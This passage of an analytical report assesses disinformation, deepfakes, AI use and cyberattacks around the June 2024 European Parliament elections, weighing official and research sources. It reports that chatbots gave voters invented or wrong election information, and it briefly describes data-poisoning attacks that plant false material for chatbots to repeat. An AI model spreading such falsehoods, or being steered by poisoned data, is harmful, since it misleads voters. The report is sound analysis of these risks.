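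The European Commission also concluded that measures and cooperation by the EU and its member states had helped the elections run smoothly overall. That is plausible, but the conclusion covers everything they did, so it is little help in judging the effect of a one-day exercise.

There is better evidence that preparation in general can help against technical attacks. In 2018, a denial-of-service attack made the Swedish Election Authority's website inaccessible for most of election night. The authority then worked on the site's security and capacity. In 2022, the site faced at least three serious attacks around election day but stayed up throughout election night. The attacks in the two years may have differed in strength, and Sweden credited technical work and cooperation rather than a tabletop exercise. Still, an exercise can help an authority find out what needs such work.

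A fake recording is much harder to rehearse for. When a results website goes down, the authority can order its own staff or contractors to switch to a backup, and everyone can see whether the site has come back. A clip on social media sits on a private company's servers, so the authority usually can't remove it. In the 2019 exercise, the players' response to false claims also depended on platforms and legal authorities. The DSA gives regulators more influence over platforms, but largely through risk assessments, audits and formal proceedings, which are slow when a clip appears two days before a vote.

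Political neutrality is also a problem. In France, the national cyber agency could help with an incident affecting a presidential candidate only if the commission overseeing the campaign approved. Declaring a damaging recording of one candidate to be fake would be even more delicate, and the agency might be wrong.

Exercises are more useful when the false claim is about the vote itself. Election officials know whether a polling station is open and whether a ballot is valid, so they can prepare a correction, agree who will give it and practise issuing it within minutes. They usually don't know what a candidate said to a journalist in private, so they can say little about a recording like the one in Slovakia beyond urging caution, even if they have rehearsed well.

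## What happened at the June 2024 elections

No one recorded an information operation capable of disrupting the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024, according to the European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024). Investigators found a good deal of manipulation, but most of it relied on imitation news sites, fake accounts, hacked pages and false captions. AI played a small part. Pro-Russian groups also attacked websites on the voting days but did little damage.

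### What the Commission's finding rests on

Officials wrote the memo for a meeting of national election authorities in October 2024. They drew on reports from EU bodies, governments, fact-checkers, researchers and platforms, and warned that these sources did not all use the same definitions and that their data were not fully comparable. The Commission had led much of the preparation for the elections, so it was partly assessing its own work.

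The European Commission's 2025 report on the elections reached nearly the same conclusion. It also said that the EU's diplomatic service had detected 42 incidents linked to Russian information manipulation, peaking between 6 and 9 June. But the report does not independently confirm the memo, because the staff document behind it cites the memo for the claim that deepfakes were not prominent, and both rely on the same fact-checkers for the share of AI-generated content.

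Election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe provide the one outside view in the European Commission's staff document. They found disinformation across member states, including deepfake videos that discredited politicians. This doesn't contradict the memo, since deepfakes can appear in several countries without being prominent in any of them, but it is a good reason not to claim that there were no deepfakes.

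The Commission described the threat as high and cited the activation of the EU's crisis arrangements as confirmation. This is weak evidence because Belgium activated them six weeks before the vote. The activation shows that governments were worried, but not what attackers later did.

### Where AI appeared

About 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers examined in the weeks before the vote contained AI-generated content, compared with 5% in the preceding months, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. These figures show no late surge in AI fakes, at least among the material that fact-checkers saw.

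Political parties also used AI. Three research groups found 131 pieces of unlabelled AI-generated content shared by parties in France, Italy and Belgium, mainly France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega. Many of the images showed EU flags and institutions, and Lega ran some as advertisements that reached an estimated 3 million users of Meta's platforms. The European parties had promised in April to label such material. The researchers counted missing labels, though, and an unlabelled image may be an obvious illustration that deceives nobody.

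Parties disclosed little of this when asked. Most of those that answered a survey said or implied that they had not used AI in their campaign materials, and the European Commission found only one party, from the Netherlands, that confirmed using AI and labelling it.

Highly manipulative deepfakes were rare. AI-made videos on TikTok showed members of the Le Pen family dancing, and a Russian-affiliated operation called CopyCop published YouTube videos that imitated the faces and voices of French and EU leaders. The staff document also describes an audio deepfake aimed at a political leader and a satirical deepfake video of the German chancellor Olaf Scholz, but both examples come from a February 2024 white paper, so neither is evidence about the final months of the campaign.

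Other cases from the same period show that deception can require little technology. FIMI-ISAC (2024), a group of organisations that share information about foreign manipulation, collected examples from the first half of the year. In one, somebody used AI to fake a conversation between the Lithuanian and Palestinian foreign ministers. In another, Belarusian state television used a fake email address to pose as a journalist from a reputable outlet and obtained real interviews with two Lithuanian presidential candidates. It then edited their statements to fit its propaganda.

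Influence operations mostly used AI for routine work such as writing comments, translating text and inventing journalists. Meta concluded that Russian operations had gained little productivity from it, and OpenAI said that its tools had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. Both companies have a commercial interest in these conclusions. Even so, the conclusions fit what investigators learned about Doppelganger, whose operators bought several OpenAI accounts but also kept producing content by hand.

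Researchers at Britain's national institute for data science and AI made the most direct attempt to judge AI's effect. They studied the British, French and European elections during June and July 2024 and concluded that AI-generated disinformation had not meaningfully affected the results, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In one count, they found just 16 confirmed viral cases.

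The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament that it had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact from AI, and gave two reasons. People spread far less misleading content through AI than by other means, such as false statements from politicians and influencers. And those who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message, so the fakes reinforced existing divisions rather than winning over undecided voters. Both reasons are plausible, but the finding does not rule out small effects, or harm other than a changed result, such as deeper hostility between parties.

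### Wrong answers from chatbots

In 2023, ENISA warned about people misusing chatbots. In 2024, researchers also found that chatbots gave false information about the elections without anyone misusing them. Democracy Reporting International, a civil society organisation, and Correctiv, a German fact-checking newsroom, asked Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT about the elections. The chatbots invented information, recommended Telegram channels that did not exist and gave incorrect details about candidates. None of the three correctly named the leading German candidates in Correctiv's test, and some answers pointed to far-right sources, according to the European Commission.

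Fact-checkers rarely see these private answers, so such errors are unlikely to appear in the 4% figure. In follow-up tests, the companies' safeguards had improved but still varied between models and languages. These experiments show that the chatbots were unreliable, but they did not measure how many voters relied on them.

### Manipulation that needed little AI

False stories about the EU made up 15% of detected disinformation in May 2024, the highest share since monitoring began a year earlier. Between May 2023 and March 2024 the share had ranged from 4% to 8%. (An Agence Europe article by Stieffatre, in *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation, according to EDPB report*, gives 11% for the start of the year, but the network's own figure for January is 5%.)

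According to EDMO's *Final Report Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), members of the network report each month how many fact-checking articles they published and how many concerned each topic. The EU share is the percentage of those articles that were about the EU. As with ENISA's incident counts, an increase may partly reflect closer monitoring, since EDMO had set up a special task force for the elections. The size of the increase makes a real rise likely, but its exact scale is uncertain.

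Only some of these stories were about voting. In Germany, people claimed that ballot papers with a hole or a cut corner were invalid, when the hole or cut was there to help blind and visually impaired voters. A false story spread in Italy that low turnout would trigger a referendum on leaving the EU. Hungarians shared a real photograph of a sign on a public toilet with a false caption claiming that the toilet alone had cost 268 million forints, which was the price of the whole project it belonged to.

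The best-documented foreign campaign was Doppelganger, which ENISA had covered in 2023 under the name RRN. During the elections, its operators imitated seven real news outlets and used 47 other fake outlets. Thousands of fake accounts on X and Facebook directed readers to more than 100 articles that mentioned the elections, mainly in France and Germany. Researchers also found over 1,200 posts on X in June that appeared to follow Doppelganger's pattern and together drew more than 4 million views.

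That works out at roughly 3,300 views per post. View counts can overstate how many people saw the posts, because one user can see several and fake accounts can inflate the count, and they don't measure changed votes. Some of the views also came after the elections, because the researchers counted the whole of June. The campaign was persistent and fairly large, but nobody has shown that it persuaded many people.

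In the spring of 2024, hackers broke into the websites of two national news agencies. On the Czech agency's site they published a false report about Ukrainians and an assassination plot against Peter Pellegrini, Slovakia's president-elect. On the Polish agency's site they claimed that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had ordered a mobilisation to send people to Ukraine. The methods resembled those of Ghostwriter, a long-running campaign from Belarus and Russia, but by October no government had formally attributed the attacks. The Polish hack happened in May according to the memo, but on 1 March according to the European Commission's staff document. May is more likely, because the news report cited in the staff document dates from 3 June.

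These two incidents most clearly support ENISA's argument that information manipulation is partly a cybersecurity problem. Each false story gained credibility from a real news agency, and better security on the agencies' websites might have stopped both. This is not true of most false stories in the campaign. Meta, for instance, reported that most of the threats it found were domestic and mainly involved small networks using fake accounts to make local political figures look more popular.

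### The attacks on websites

ENISA monitored DDoS attacks during the voting and reported very few incidents, with little impact. Attackers most often targeted transport websites, followed by government and healthcare sites. Most targets were in Ireland, Poland and Italy. NoName057, the most active group, successfully hit websites in nine member states. On 6 June it had announced on Telegram that at least nine groups would attack Europe's internet infrastructure together.

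National authorities reported further attacks:

| Country | What attackers targeted |
|---|---|
| Bulgaria | State cloud systems, in two attacks that the authorities neutralised |
| Czechia | Three targets, none of them election infrastructure |
| Ireland | Several sites, including one for voter registration |
| Netherlands | The websites of three political parties, and public transport companies |
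| Spain | The websites of regional parliaments and airports |

Five of the almost 60 parties that answered the Commission's survey reported cyber incidents. One European party said a DDoS attack had disrupted access to its website for about eight hours. Two parties said they had seen no more DDoS and phishing activity than usual.

The European Commission interpreted the attacks as attempts to get attention. The outages were short, but even a brief outage can win a group publicity. The attackers did not try to cause lasting damage, and the timing closely followed the voting dates in different countries.

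Dutch military intelligence saw another motive, reporting that Russian hacktivists had attacked party and public transport websites partly to make it harder for people to vote. The timing and weak effects of the attacks don't show which motive the attackers had. Someone who wanted to obstruct voting would also choose election day, and the weak effects may reflect limited skill or good defences. The choice of transport sites fits the Dutch explanation a little better, though these groups also attack such sites when there is no election. The attackers may have had both motives, but there is no sign that they kept many people from voting.

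### Were the fears exaggerated?

Some commentators thought so within weeks. Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024) contrasted the official findings with alarming press reports from the week of the vote and questioned whether the disinformation efforts had existed at all. That goes too far, given the evidence on Doppelganger alone. Carr and Köhler's more careful *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024) looked at elections around the world and concluded that AI-enabled disinformation had been less common and less effective than widely expected. The European figures are consistent with the conclusion that it was less common.

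The absence of major incidents does not show that the EU's preparations worked, although the European Commission wrote that it "demonstrates the EU's preparedness". The elections would have looked much the same if nobody had attempted a major operation, and there is no similar election without the preparations to compare them with.

Parts of this reply can be tested. Bulgaria's account of neutralising two attacks is decent evidence that technical defences helped there. The platforms' record is mixed. Fact-checkers and civil society groups sent them 18 urgent notifications through a rapid response system, and the platforms acted on 12. But a study of 1,321 posts that fact-checkers had identified as disinformation found no visible action on 45% of them. Meta acted on around 80% of the posts on its services and YouTube on only 25%, though platforms can also limit a post's reach in ways that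 outsiders can't see. Stieffatre reports that some companies made improvements, but that these cannot be directly linked to the Commission's guidelines for platforms.

A second reply is that fact-checkers miss what people share in private. This is true, and was also a problem with the Slovak recording in 2023. Fact-checkers can examine a clip in a WhatsApp group only if a member passes it on. The available data cannot show whether private channels contained more AI-generated material than public ones, so this reply is a reason for caution but not evidence that many deepfakes went undetected. The same applies to tailored messages, one of ENISA's main concerns in 2023, because the companies' reports did not cover them.

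The 4% figure, like ENISA's percentages in 2023, measures neither reach nor effect. An article about a deepfake counts the same whether a hundred people saw the fake or a million. This weakens the case for alarm as much as the case for calm, because the 15% figure for stories about the EU has the same limitation. The European Commission acknowledges in its staff document that it is hard to know whether disinformation changes how people vote.

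The operators of a pro-Russian campaign known as Operation Overload also targeted fact-checkers' attention. They sent fake material to 800 fact-checking organisations and newsrooms and asked them to verify it. Fact-checkers published more than 250 articles debunking these fakes. Any of those articles included in the monthly totals would partly reflect what the operators wanted fact-checkers to work on.

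On balance, the fear that a deepfake would disrupt the European elections was exaggerated, or at least premature. A successful fake would have affected the result less than in a presidential race, because the elections were 27 national contests with seats shared out in proportion to votes. The evidence is much less informative about slower harms, such as the "liar's dividend", where a politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. Researchers warned about this in 2024, but it would not show up in any of the official figures.

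### What followed

ENISA was cautious about AI in its next annual threat report, published in 2024. It wrote that some attackers were "experimenting with AI for information manipulation", apparently to see how it could help them, and again noted that AI was helping to run websites with little human oversight. It also described growing links between states and supposed hacktivists, which is relevant to who was behind the DDoS attacks.

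The 2024 figures reflect the tools available that spring and are a poor guide to what current systems can do. In an analysis of 2025 elections, The Alan Turing Institute found that people had used AI for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. It also described data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat. The chatbots had misled voters by accident in 2024, but poisoning gives an attacker a way to choose the false answers they give.

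On 10 November 2026 the Commission published draft changes to its 2024 election guidelines for platforms, citing the rapid development of generative AI and increasingly sophisticated manipulation. Its *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* lists measures to deter manipulation, make recommender systems safer and better protect candidates. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) notes that the guidelines apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. The consultation closed on 23 November. The next European Parliament elections are due in 2029, so platforms will probably apply the revised guidelines to national elections first.
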